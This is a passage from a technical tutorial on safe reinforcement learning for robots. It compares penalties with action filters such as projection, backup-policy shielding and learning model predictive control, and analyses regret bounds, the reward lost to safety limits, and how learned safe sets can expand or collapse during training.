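A penalty for leaving the data-defined set takes effect only after the agent has left. It makes the agent less likely to repeat the action, but it doesn't prevent the first exit, or later ones while the value estimates are still rough. Even a trained policy may keep a small chance $q$ of an exit at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one exit in $n$ steps is

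$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the chance $q$ of leaving the region at each step is 0.1 percent and steps are independent, the chance of at least one exit in 1,000 steps is 63 percent. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. To keep the chance of an exit below 1 percent over the same period, $q$ must be about one in 100,000. Real exits tend to cluster, so the true chance is lower, but with $q$ at 0.1 percent the average is still one exit per 1,000 steps.

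If leaving the region even once could do damage, a program has to check each action before the robot carries it out. To do this, the program needs a way to predict where the action leads.

### The nearest permitted action

*Projection* replaces a forbidden action with the permitted action closest to it. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, write the rule as

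$$u^\perp = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, \mathbb{S}(s)} \lVert u - \pi(s) \rVert^2$$

where π(s) is the action the policy proposes in state $s$ and $\mathbb{S}(s)$ is the set of permitted actions there. If the proposal is permitted, it is its own nearest neighbour and nothing changes.

An action belongs in $\mathbb{S}(s)$ only if the system can stay safe forever after taking it. Suppose the cart from the wall example is at 9 metres and moving at 1.3 m/s, and the policy proposes accelerating at 0.8 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The cart would then be at 9.13 metres, still short of the wall at 10 metres, but moving at 1.38 m/s it could not stop before 10.09 metres. The largest acceleration that still lets it avoid the wall is 0.18 m/s², so the cart accelerates at that rate instead. On the next step, it has to brake almost fully.

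Projection fails if no action is permitted, which can easily happen with a set built by the distance rule. The braking cart at 8.2 metres and 1.7 m/s, for example, leaves its set whatever it does. Moving obstacles can cause the same problem. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, simulated a vehicle that had to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles. Projection reduced collisions from 31.7 to 0.8 percent of runs. In one of the remaining collisions, four obstacles closed in from three directions and no acceleration satisfied all the safety limits.

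The nearest permitted action is also not always the best. Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar and can avoid it by steering at least 20 degrees left or 30 degrees right. The policy proposes going straight, so projection turns the robot left, even if the right-hand route is much shorter. For methods that learn action values, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the permitted action with the best value instead of the nearest.

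### Handing control to a backup policy

A backup policy can replace the search for a permitted action. *Model predictive shielding*, which *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses as a baseline, works as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, and a model predicts the next state.
2. From that state, the program simulates the backup policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulation stays safe and ends in a small region where a simple controller can hold the system indefinitely, the robot carries out the proposed action.
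4. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

If the model is exact and the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover, the robot always remains in such a state. The program accepts an action only if it passes the check. Otherwise, the backup policy continues a recovery that the program has already simulated. PI-SRL's handover does not guarantee this, because it checks only how far the current state is from the stored cases.

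In the cart example, the backup policy is to brake fully. If the cart accelerated as proposed, it could no longer stop before the wall, so the program rejects the proposal. The cart then brakes at 1 m/s², although it could safely have accelerated at 0.18 m/s². Handover therefore changes the robot's behaviour more abruptly than projection does, and the robot can switch rapidly between the two policies near the boundary.

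### Plans that end in a recorded state

*Learning model predictive control* uses the recordings themselves. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) describes a controller that stores every state of every successful run, along with the cost of the rest of that run. At each step, the controller searches for the lowest-cost $N$-step plan that stays within the known limits and ends in a stored state. The cost of a plan includes the stored cost of getting from its last state to the goal. The robot carries out the first action, and the controller plans again.

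In a deterministic system, the controller can always find a valid plan because each state on a successful trajectory has a recorded continuation to the goal. Suppose the current plan has four steps and ends in the recorded state $z$. After the robot takes the first action, three steps remain. Adding the action recorded at $z$ gives a new four-step plan that ends in the next recorded state, $z'$. The same argument applies at every later step. Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the cost never rises from one run to the next.

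Only the end of a plan has to be a recorded state, so the controller can find shortcuts through places the demonstrator never visited. In a simulation, a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run took 39 steps, and after four more runs the controller needed only 16. The first run can be slow and cautious, such as a very slow lap in a race car. The designer has to specify the obstacle, because the recordings restrict only where a plan ends, not the states along the way. LS3 plans in a similar way, but uses a classifier instead of the list of recorded states.

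### Where the argument breaks

**Between recorded states.** The proof covers the recorded states but not the balls that the distance rule draws around them. For some systems, it extends to averages of recorded states. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017), a follow-up for linear systems, uses the convex hull of the recordings. Suppose action $u_1$ takes the system from $x_1$ to $x_1'$, and $u_2$ takes it from $x_2$ to $x_2'$. In a linear system with $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, the average of the two actions takes the average state to the average of the next states:

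$$A\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + B\,\frac{u_1+u_2}{2} = \frac{x_1'+x_2'}{2}$$

If the limits on states and actions are convex, the average also respects them, so the system can stay in the hull.

A steered robot is a nonlinear system. Suppose one recording shows it driving north beside a wall and another shows it driving south past the same point, with the wall to the east. The headings are 90 and −90 degrees. The convex hull of the recorded points includes their average, 0 degrees, which points at the wall. Rosolia and Borrelli write that using the hull for nonlinear systems generally loses the guarantees, although it has worked in real time for autonomous racing. The hull is attractive because searching separate recorded points is slow.

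A gust of wind or a slipping wheel can keep the robot from arriving exactly where the plan predicted, and the recorded action may then no longer bring it to the next recorded state. In *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2019) therefore replace the recorded states with all states that the system could reach under any disturbance up to a known size. They prove that the system can stay in the convex hull of these states under any such disturbance. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) also builds such a set from one run to the next.

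The exact method takes a lot of computation because the planner has to check every sequence of extreme disturbances. If a disturbance has four extreme values, a three-step plan has 64 sequences and a ten-step plan has more than a million. The practical version estimates the set from simulated runs, which can miss rare disturbances. In a two-variable test, the system left the estimated set on about 3.6 percent of steps when Rosolia and Borrelli built it from 100 runs, and on about 0.3 percent when they used 1,000. By the formula above, even 0.3 percent gives a 26 percent chance of an exit within 100 steps.

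The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts, so an error in the model can lead to a crash. Suppose the cart is at 8 metres and moving at 1.9 m/s, and in the model its brakes slow it by 1 m/s each second. The model then predicts that full braking will stop the cart safely at 9.81 metres. If worn brakes slow it by only 0.8 m/s each second, the cart needs 2.26 metres to stop and hits the wall. Planning again at every step doesn't help, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can.

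### PS2-RL: a safe set built from a backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* introduces PS2-RL, a method that combines a backup policy with projection. Simulations of the backup policy define the safe set, so the method doesn't need recorded trajectories. The designer has to supply an exact deterministic model of the dynamics and a description of the failure states.

In the lane-keeping task, a simulated vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre and keep its heading within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. PS2-RL builds the safe set in three steps:

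1. The designer chooses a small *base set* around a steady state, here driving straight at 5 m/s, and proves that a simple linear controller keeps the vehicle inside it.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach the base set. Arriving safely after $N$ steps scores $\beta^N$, and a failure scores 0. With β = 0.92, arriving in 5 steps scores 0.66 and arriving in 20 steps scores 0.19, so the policy learns to recover quickly.
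3. A state is in the safe set if the backup policy, simulated from that state, avoids failure and is in the base set after one second.

This set is control invariant because following the backup policy always keeps the vehicle inside it. The learned policy doesn't need its own safety proof. If it is poor, fewer states pass the simulation test and the set is smaller, but the guarantee still holds.

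When PS2-RL trains the task policy, it simulates the backup policy again at every step. It then calculates how the current action would change the safety margin at each point of that simulation. This gives linear limits on the action, 89 of them in the lane task, and PS2-RL projects the proposed action onto the set of actions that satisfy them all. The calculation took about a third of a millisecond on a graphics card, well within the 50 milliseconds between actions.

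In the second task, a simulated quadrotor flies a vertical loop under a 3-metre ceiling. In both tasks, the reward encourages the policy to break the limit because the target path crosses it. The path swings 2.5 metres to each side in the lane task, and the top of the loop is half a metre above the ceiling. The penalty baselines subtract 1 or 1,000 for every step that ends in an unsafe state. Each percentage in the table covers 10,000 test episodes from ten training runs, and the error is the distance from the target path.

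| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
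| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL with the learned backup policy was always safe. It stayed about as close to the target as any other method in the lane task, and much closer in the quadrotor task. With the penalty of 1,000, the quadrotor's worst violation was only 4 millimetres. The experiments included no penalty between 1 and 1,000, and one in that range may balance safety and accuracy better.

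The table covers only finished policies, so it understates the advantage of projection. PS2-RL's guarantee holds for any task policy, including an untrained one, so it also applies during training. A policy trained with a penalty has no such guarantee, either during training or afterwards.

The learned backup policy enlarges the safe set, which gives the agent more states in which to carry out the task. In the quadrotor task, the learned policy could recover from 84 percent of the test states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one. For the vehicle at 5 m/s, the safe set of a learned policy with three seconds to recover covered 98 percent of the largest control invariant set.

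The main limitation is that the guarantee assumes an exact model, so it doesn't cover gusts, worn parts or errors in the position estimate. The method also requires every run to start inside the safe set, and the paper includes no tests on real hardware.

### Tubes computed backwards from the goal

A *backward reachable set* contains the states from which a system can reach a target safely within a given time. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, compute a chain of such sets along a planned trajectory. They start with a region inside the target. For each earlier step, they look for states from which some permitted action leads into the next region, even under the worst disturbance. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the dynamics and allows for that approximation's largest possible error.

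The result is a tube around the trajectory, like the one the distance rule produces, but the dynamics determine its width at each step, so it is narrow where small deviations are hard to correct. Every state in the tube has a safe action that leads to the next part of it.

Finding that action normally means solving an optimisation problem at each step. Xu and colleagues instead train a neural network to steer the system towards the centre of the next region. Their proof covers the tube but not the network, so they test the network. For each of three planned trajectories in a simulated car task, all 1,000 test runs avoided the obstacles and reached the target. From these results, conformal calibration gives a probability of at least 99.9 percent that a new run under the same conditions will succeed. That bound allows a failure rate of 0.1 percent per run, which would mean a 63 percent chance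 of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs.

The network also worked from some starting states outside the tube, including one where the optimisation-based controller found no valid action. The tube is therefore a cautious estimate of where this network is safe.

### Which action the agent learns from

When a filter changes an action, the learning program needs a record of the action the robot carried out. For example, if the policy proposes accelerating at 0.8 m/s² near the wall, the filter reduces this to 0.18, and the program records the result as the outcome of 0.8, it learns that strong acceleration near the wall is harmless.

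Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have a related problem. Suppose the filter limits a robot's speed to 1 m/s and the policy proposes 1.2. Proposing 1.3 instead would not change the robot's speed, but without a correction, the method still calculates an update for the proposed speed. Gros and colleagues derive a correction that removes the parts of the update that the filter blocks. The robot can then still learn to steer better while its speed is at the limit. If the limits leave only one possible action, the corrected update is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state.

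Chen and Liu tested how much it helps the agent to know when the filter has replaced its action. In one version, the filter was hidden in the environment, so the agent didn't know. It needed 254 episodes on average to reach the target reward and succeeded in 50.2 percent of runs. In the other version, the agent knew which action the vehicle had carried out and used the replacements as demonstrations. It needed 26 episodes on average and succeeded in 89.8 percent of runs. The collision rate was 0.8 percent in both versions.

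The difference in episodes probably overstates the benefit. Training runs that never reached the target counted as 1,000 episodes, so a few of them could account for most of the first average. The second version also changed both the agent's knowledge and its use of demonstrations. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states reduced the number of episodes to 23, which suggests that poor exploration was a large part of the problem. Adding a penalty to the correction did not help, as the agent then needed 331 episodes and succeeded in 43.8 percent of runs.

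PS2-RL stores the corrected action and takes the projection into account when it updates the policy. In the quadrotor task, this reduced tracking errors by 41 to 45 percent compared with adding the projection only after training. But when the researchers removed the projection from their most accurate trained policy, it exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes. A filter used during training should therefore stay active afterwards, unless separate tests show that the policy is safe without it.

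Hao and colleagues apply projection to the learning update instead of the action. When an update for higher reward conflicts with one for lower risk, they remove the conflicting part of each and combine the rest. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each combined update raises reward and lowers risk. This makes the policy safer over time, but it doesn't block dangerous actions in the meantime.

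### When a penalty is enough

A penalty is enough if exits during training do no damage, as in a simulator, and the finished policy's exit rate is acceptable for the job. The acceptable rate depends on how long the robot runs. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift, so at one exit per 100,000 steps it leaves the set about three times per shift. If one exit in 50 leads to a failure, the robot fails about once every 17 shifts. This may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair, but not for a robot that carries patients.

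If the robot learns on real hardware and failure would be serious, the designer should block dangerous actions from the first step. With a reliable model, projection onto a control invariant set is usually the best choice because it changes the robot's behaviour least. If the designer has a trusted controller but finding the permitted actions is too difficult, a backup policy is simpler. Planning back to recorded states suits a task that the robot repeats many times under nearly identical conditions.

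Without a model, a program can't check an action in advance. The designer can still hand control to a backup policy at the boundary, but θ must then be small enough that the backup policy has time to recover after the exit.

A designer can also block actions that lead to known failures and only penalise exits from the data-defined set, since many of those exits are harmless.

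## What the boundary saves and costs in exploration

An agent that stays inside the boundary has fewer states to explore, so it usually finds a good policy sooner, but it can't find a better one that goes outside. Ainsworth and colleagues show both effects with learned emergency stops. They derive limits on the reward lost and compare learning with and without the stops.

### Two kinds of loss

In the modified task, every reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts at most $H$ steps. The agent earns the usual rewards while it is inside the set. If it leaves, the episode ends and all remaining rewards are 0. Since no reward can be lower than 0, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. For example, a robot could earn 0 per step until it reaches its goal and 1 per step afterward. With $H$ = 200, a robot that arrives after 40 steps scores 160, and one that leaves the set on the way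 scores 0.

*Regret* is the reward a learner misses during training compared with a better policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy π in one episode, $\pi^*$ the best policy in the original task, and $\hat\pi^*$ the best policy in the modified task. After $T$ steps of training,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \underbrace{\left\lceil \tfrac{T}{H} \right\rceil \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi^*)\big]}_{\text{permanent loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_T(\hat\pi^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R_T(\text{learner})\big]}_{\text{learning cost}}$$

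where $R_T$ is the total reward over the $T$ steps in the modified task. The permanent loss recurs in every episode, however long the agent trains, because the set excludes better behaviour. The learning cost is the reward the agent misses while it is still worse than $\hat\pi^*$, and it tends to fall as the set shrinks.

Suppose the set cuts the total learning cost from 30,000 to 10,000, but the best policy inside it earns 2 less per episode. After 10,000 episodes, this permanent loss cancels the saving of 20,000. If leaving the set does no harm, the designer can avoid this by removing the stops once the agent performs well and continuing to train it in the full task.

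Ainsworth and colleagues quote a general bound on the learning cost from earlier work, roughly

$$\sqrt{H|S||A|T} + H^2|S|^2|A|$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the number of states divides the second term by 4 but the first by only 1.4. The bound explains why a smaller set helps, but it is too loose to predict by how much. With $H$ = 200, 64 states and four actions, the second term alone is 655 million. Regret can't exceed the number of steps, since each step earns at most 1, so the bound gives no information for the first 3.3 million episodes.

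### Which states the set can leave out

Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the demonstrator visits state $s$ at least once in an episode. If the set contains every state with $h(s)$ above zero, the best policy in the modified task is at least as good as the demonstrator. The proof has three steps:

1. Adding the stops never raises a policy's score, because a stop only replaces later rewards with zeros.
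2. The demonstrator never leaves the set, so it scores the same with and without the stops.
3. The best policy with the stops scores at least as much as the demonstrator does with them.

The result still holds after the designer removes the stops. It requires that the learning program can represent the demonstrator's behaviour and that rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, stopping early could raise a policy's score, and the first step would fail.

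The designer can also leave out states that the demonstrator rarely visits. If their visit probabilities add up to ξ, the best policy in the modified task scores at most ξ$H$ less than the demonstrator. With ξ = 0.01 and $H$ = 200, the average loss is at most 2, because the demonstrator would enter one of these states in at most 1 percent of episodes and no episode can lose more than 200.

Adding up the probabilities often overstates the loss. Suppose the demonstrator takes a detour through the same 20 states in 1 percent of episodes. Excluding all 20 from the set gives ξ = 0.2 and a bound of 40. But the demonstrator leaves the set in only 1 percent of episodes, so the loss is at most 2.

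In a continuous task, the probability of visiting any exact state is usually zero, so Ainsworth and colleagues use the share of time the demonstrator spends in each region. If the regions left out hold a share ρ of that time, the loss is at most ρ$H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. Guaranteeing a small loss therefore requires a very small ρ. Even a share of 1 percent could mean two steps in every 200-step run, which would end every run early. To limit the loss to 2 out of 200, ρ can be at most 0.00005, or one recorded state in 20,000.

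### Ten recordings or 1.5 million

The designer doesn't know $h(s)$ and has to estimate it as the fraction of recorded runs that visit $s$. With ten runs, the lowest estimate above zero is 0.1, so an allowance of ξ = 0.01 removes only states that no recorded run visited. Removing a state that even one run visited takes at least 100 runs under that allowance.

For $n$ recorded runs and any error ε above zero, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $(\xi+\varepsilon)H$ with probability at least

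$$1 - |S|\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n/|S|^2}$$

For 95 percent confidence, this requires

$$n \ge \frac{|S|^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|S|}{0.05}$$

For a grid of 64 states and ε = 0.1, the bound calls for about 1.5 million runs and still allows an extra loss of 20 out of 200. In the grid-world experiment, 10 runs were enough to build a very good set.

The bound is loose because the proof allows for the worst error in every state at once. For the errors to add up to no more than 0.1, each of the 64 estimates has to be within about 0.0016 of the truth. In practice, most of these errors are small or affect states that hardly matter.

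A designer can get a similar guarantee from far fewer runs by fixing the set first and then recording new runs by the demonstrator. The argument behind the ξ$H$ bound also shows that the loss is at most $H$ times the probability that the demonstrator leaves the set. With 150 new runs, a standard inequality gives 95 percent confidence that this probability is at most 0.1 above the fraction of those runs that leave the set. If no new run leaves the set, 29 runs are enough to show with the same confidence that the probability is below 10 percent. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states, so this check also works in continuous tasks.

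### What the experiments measured

The grid world is a frozen lake with holes. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The ice is slippery, so a command to go left moves the agent left, up or down with equal probability. An agent that falls into a hole has a 1 percent chance of getting out at each step.

Ainsworth and colleagues computed the best policy for the whole lake and used it as the demonstrator. They then removed the half of the states that this policy visited least. Two standard learning algorithms reached good performance much faster on the smaller lake, with only slightly lower final reward. In a separate test with a planning algorithm, removing more states sped up the calculation until the removed states included some that the agent needed to reach the goal.

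Because a designer who already had the best policy would not need to train another, Ainsworth and colleagues also tried weaker demonstrators, made by adding noise to the best policy's value estimates. The best policy inside the resulting set was still good. This is encouraging, but noise makes a demonstrator wander, which adds useful states to the set. The result may not hold for a demonstrator who always takes the same long route and so does not add those states.

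The continuous tasks were balancing a pendulum and running with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. For these tasks, the set was a box with a minimum and a maximum for each state variable. Without the stops, the pendulum agent at first spun the pendulum as fast as it could, and many HalfCheetah agents learned to flip over and slide along the ground. With the stops, which ended such episodes early, the agents learned faster and more reliably, and the final HalfCheetah policies were better.

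With 48 repetitions per setting, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. In *CRAX*, a suite of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the 95 percent confidence interval around a final score was about ±40 percent with three repetitions and ±22 percent with five.

The size of the saving is less certain because the speedup doesn't account for the training used to set the box limits. Ainsworth and colleagues set these limits by first training several policies without stops and recording the best one.

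A box also includes combinations of values that never occurred together. The cart that braked from 1.5 m/s at 8 metres to a stop at 9.125 metres produces a box that includes the corner (9.125 m, 1.5 m/s). Both values are within the recorded ranges, but the cart needs 1.125 metres to stop from that speed and the wall is only 0.875 metres away.

The study measures learning speed and does not count harm. The grid-world results show performance against the number of states visited, so they leave out the time needed to restart after an exit, which matters on a real robot. If training takes 100,000 steps and episodes last 20 steps on average, someone has to reset the robot 5,000 times. At a minute per reset, the resets take about 83 hours. With 200-step episodes, they would take about 8 hours.

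The method also assumes that someone or something can stop the agent in time. A simulator resets an agent that leaves the set, but a real robot has to brake. If it is half a metre from the stairs and moving at 1.5 m/s, it will fall even if a person presses the stop button at once.

A high score doesn't show that the finished policy stays inside the set. As with a finite penalty, a policy that occasionally exits can average a higher score than one that never does. For example, a route might score 180 when completed but trigger the stop in one episode out of ten, before the robot has earned any reward. Its average is 162, which is higher than that of a route inside the set that scores 150.

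A study of harm would count violations throughout training, as Tomilin and colleagues do for several algorithms. On a task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, the algorithm P3O met the safety budget by the end of training but exceeded it by more than 100 percent on average during training.

### The robot that never leaves its starting point

The starting point is in every recording, so a robot that never moves never leaves the set. In the example with $H$ = 200, it could stand still for all 200 steps and learn almost nothing. Ainsworth and colleagues propose a *time-dependent set* to prevent this. For each step $t$, the set $S_t$ contains only the states where the demonstrator is reasonably likely to be at that step. The demonstrator soon moves away from the starting point, so a robot that stays there is outside the set within a few steps, and the episode ends.

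Time-dependent sets need more data and more memory. Ten runs of 200 steps give 2,000 recorded states for a single set, but only ten for each time-dependent set. Time-dependent sets can also stop a robot for moving faster than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always reaches a doorway at step 50, a robot that gets there at step 30 is outside $S_{30}$, even though it is on the same route. The best policy within the sets is still at least as good as the demonstrator, but the sets can rule out the simplest improvement, doing the same thing faster.

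A limit on visits avoids this problem. The designer counts the time steps at which each state belongs to the time-dependent sets, and the episode ends if the agent visits the state more often than that. This soon stops a robot that waits at the starting point, but not a fast one. However, the agent must track its past visits to know when the episode will end, which adds information to the state and could cancel part of the benefit of a smaller set. Ainsworth and colleagues left the testing of both ideas to future work.

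Recent work on humanoid robots uses a form of time-dependent set. The robot learns to copy a recorded movement in a simulator, and the episode ends if it strays too far from where the recording is at that moment. *ASAP* (2025) starts with a limit of 1.5 metres and gradually tightens it to 0.3 metres, so that the robot can learn to balance before it has to follow the movement closely. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) ends the episode if the pelvis is more than 0.25 metres from its reference position. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) allows up to three seconds outside its limits, so that the episode doesn't end while the robot is recovering. These robots lose little by keeping to the recording's timing, because the timing is part of the movement they are copying.

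### When the demonstrator is a low standard

Matching the demonstrator is more useful in some tasks than in others. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's tests, human demonstrators earned more reward than the unconstrained learner when pushing a box, but less when reaching a goal among hazards.

A skilled demonstrator can also be limited by the controls. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, recorded people moving a robot arm with a joystick that controls one axis at a time. A policy that copied these recordings took 100 seconds to pick up an object. The policy trained with Li and colleagues' method moved several axes at once and took 12 seconds.

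A grid-world test shows why a data-defined set would block such improvements. The demonstrators, who could move only horizontally and vertically, went along the top row and down the right-hand column. The learning agent could also move diagonally. On an 8×8 grid, the demonstrators' route takes 14 moves and the diagonal route takes 7. An emergency stop built from the recordings would end the episode at the first step of the diagonal route. Inside the set, the agent could save only one move, by cutting the corner.

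Li and colleagues found the diagonal by rewarding progress outside the demonstrations. Their program learns from the demonstrations how far each familiar state is from the goal. If a run leaves the familiar states 40 steps from the goal and returns to them 20 steps from the goal, the program assigns the states in between distances that fall gradually from 40 to 20. An earlier method treated all unfamiliar states as no progress. This acted like a soft boundary, and the agent kept to the demonstrated route. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) goes further and adds a reward for visiting states away from the demonstrations. Its agents outperformed the demonstrators in Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

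Li and colleagues measured success by speed and task completion, so their results don't show how often such exploration leads to harm, but they do show that the permanent loss can be large. If the demonstrator's controls ruled out the best behaviour, more recordings with the same controls would not add it to the set.

### Reward lost to safety limits in recent tests

Tomilin and colleagues trained one unconstrained algorithm, PPO, and seven algorithms that account for safety costs. They repeated each experiment ten times and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25 per episode. For some of the tasks, the table compares PPO's reward with the highest reward of any safe policy.

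| Task | PPO | Best safe policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle inside wide limits | 127.0 | 114.5 | −10% |
| Circle inside narrow limits | 127.5 | 57.7 | −55% |
| Six-legged walk, two feet kept off the ground | 16.8 | 16.6 | −1% |
| Six-legged walk, four feet kept off the ground | 15.6 | 0.1 | −99% |
| Reach goals among hazards, medium difficulty | 30.0 | 73.3 | +144% |

The circle task is the closest to staying inside a data-defined set, because leaving a permitted region counts as a safety violation. The agent earns the most reward by circling at a fixed distance from the centre. With the narrow limits, PPO circled outside the region for the whole episode, so a safe policy has to give up some reward, and more training would not recover it.

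On the goal-reaching task, the best safe policy earned more than twice as much reward as PPO. No rule prevented PPO from using the same policy, so it had not found the best one available. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't reliably measure how much reward is lost by requiring safety.

Tuning can also change the result. On a box-pushing task, plain PPO earned a reward of 64.5 and a Lagrangian version earned 26.6, or 59 percent less. Most of that gap came from poor learning, not from the safety constraint. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on how much PPO can change the policy in one update, the Lagrangian version earned about 81 and still met the safety budget.

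The learning algorithm can permanently limit the agent's reward even when a good safe policy exists. In a small example from Wagner and colleagues, an agent has to pass through a second state to earn its reward, and one of the actions there is unsafe. The agent should keep going to the second state and learn to avoid that action, but an algorithm that always reduces the cost as fast as possible also teaches it to avoid the state. If the agent initially goes there half the time, it can never earn more than half of the best safe reward. SB-TRPO addresses this by requiring only a fraction of the possible cost reduction in each update, which leaves room to improve the reward.

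Safety filters need not reduce the final reward below that of the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest control invariant safe set. This filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe, so the best filtered policy is as good as the best safe one. On Safety Gymnasium tasks, training with the filter produced no violations and a final reward at least as high as training without a filter.

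A data-defined set is usually smaller than the set in this proof, so a filter based on it also blocks some safe actions. Suppose the best policy overall scores 180 but takes a dangerous shortcut, the best safe policy scores 170, and the best policy inside the data-defined set scores 150. Requiring safety then lowers the score by 10, and the designer's limited knowledge of what is safe lowers it by another 20. Better knowledge can reduce only the 20-point loss.

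It would help to know in advance how much reward a filter will cost. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss:

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}$$

Here ε is the largest difference in value between a single action and the policy's usual behaviour, and δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, keeping the loss below 10 requires δ below about 0.0000005, so the filter could hardly intervene. The bound also requires δ to be finite, but if a policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, projection can make δ infinite by moving many of them to the same point on the boundary.

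The designer has to measure the lost reward in a simulator. If longer training or better settings keep raising the reward, the agent is still learning and the boundary may not be the problem. If the reward has levelled off and the agent spends much of its time close to the boundary, the boundary probably excludes something useful. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian algorithm with safety budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it, so a designer who tests only looser limits may underestimate how much stricter ones reduce the reward.

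## Widening the set during training

A fixed boundary limits the reward the agent can earn. In the earlier example, the best safe policy scores 170, but the agent can't score above 150 until the data-defined set grows. The simplest way to enlarge the set is to add every state that the agent survives, together with a ball of radius θ around it. This is unsafe even when every survival is recorded correctly.

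One problem is that harm can occur some time after the state that leads to it. The corridor robot is still unharmed when it is half a metre from the stairs and moving at 0.8 m/s, so a program that adds states to the set as the robot passes through them would wrongly add this one. Adding states only at the end of the run avoids this mistake, provided the run lasts long enough for the harm to occur.

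A trajectory can be safe by luck, which is hard to rule out. If a robot falls from a slippery ledge once in ten crossings on average, it still has a 90 percent chance of crossing safely the first time. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a fall is below 1 percent, the designer needs 299 crossings in a row without a fall.

A near miss can also add dangerous nearby states to the set. A cart at rest at 9.9 metres, just short of the wall at 10, is safe, but with θ at 0.39 the ball around that state includes (9.95 m, 0.35 m/s), from which the cart hits the wall. The agent may then survive near the edge of the new ball, which extends the set again. PI-SRL limits this growth by adding states only from episodes with nearly the best reward so far, but a high reward is not evidence of safety.

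### How a learned set collapses

A set that the program keeps relearning can also shrink. Quessy and colleagues observed this with LS3's planning method, in which a classifier estimates whether a state belongs to a successful run. They tested how many demonstrations the method needs on three simulated navigation tasks with camera images:

- SimplePointBot steers around a block by choosing its velocity.
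- Bottleneck also involves choosing a velocity, but the robot has to pass through a narrow pipe between two chambers.
- SimpleVelocityBot steers around a block by choosing its acceleration, and the images don't show its speed.

SimplePointBot earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations, and the same happened in Bottleneck with fewer than 50. SimpleVelocityBot did not learn a reliable policy with any number of demonstrations tested. Its images don't show the robot's speed, which is a problem for the boundary as well as the policy. A slow robot and a fast one can produce the same image, so a set of images has to include both or neither.

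The failures came from a feedback loop. A policy trained on few demonstrations often misses the goal, and the classifier learns from these runs that the states they visited are outside the set. The planner then has fewer states to aim for, so the robot misses the goal more often. After 50 rounds of online training, the classifier rated almost every state as unsafe, and SimplePointBot stayed at its starting position.

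A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. With the setting that Quessy and colleagues used, LS3's training target for a state is 1 in a successful run and $0.3\,f(s')$ in an unsuccessful one, where $f(s')$ is the classifier's score for the next state. Suppose 25 successful demonstrations and 75 later failures all pass through the same stretch of floor, and neighbouring states there have the same score $f$. The score then settles where

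$$f = 0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.3\,f$$

which gives 0.32. Before the failures it was 1. The floor is as safe as before, but the robot has become worse at reaching the goal from it.

### Optimistic forgetting

Quessy and colleagues' remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, removes the last 25 episodes from the training data if the normalised return over those episodes is below 0.5. The demonstrations then remain a large part of the data, and the set stays open towards the goal. The method assumes that some demonstrations reach the goal.

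The printed algorithm differs from this description because its condition joins the 25-episode interval and the low return with "or", so it would delete data every 25 episodes even when the robot is doing well. The version in the text fits the purpose better, and anyone reproducing the method should check which one they implemented.

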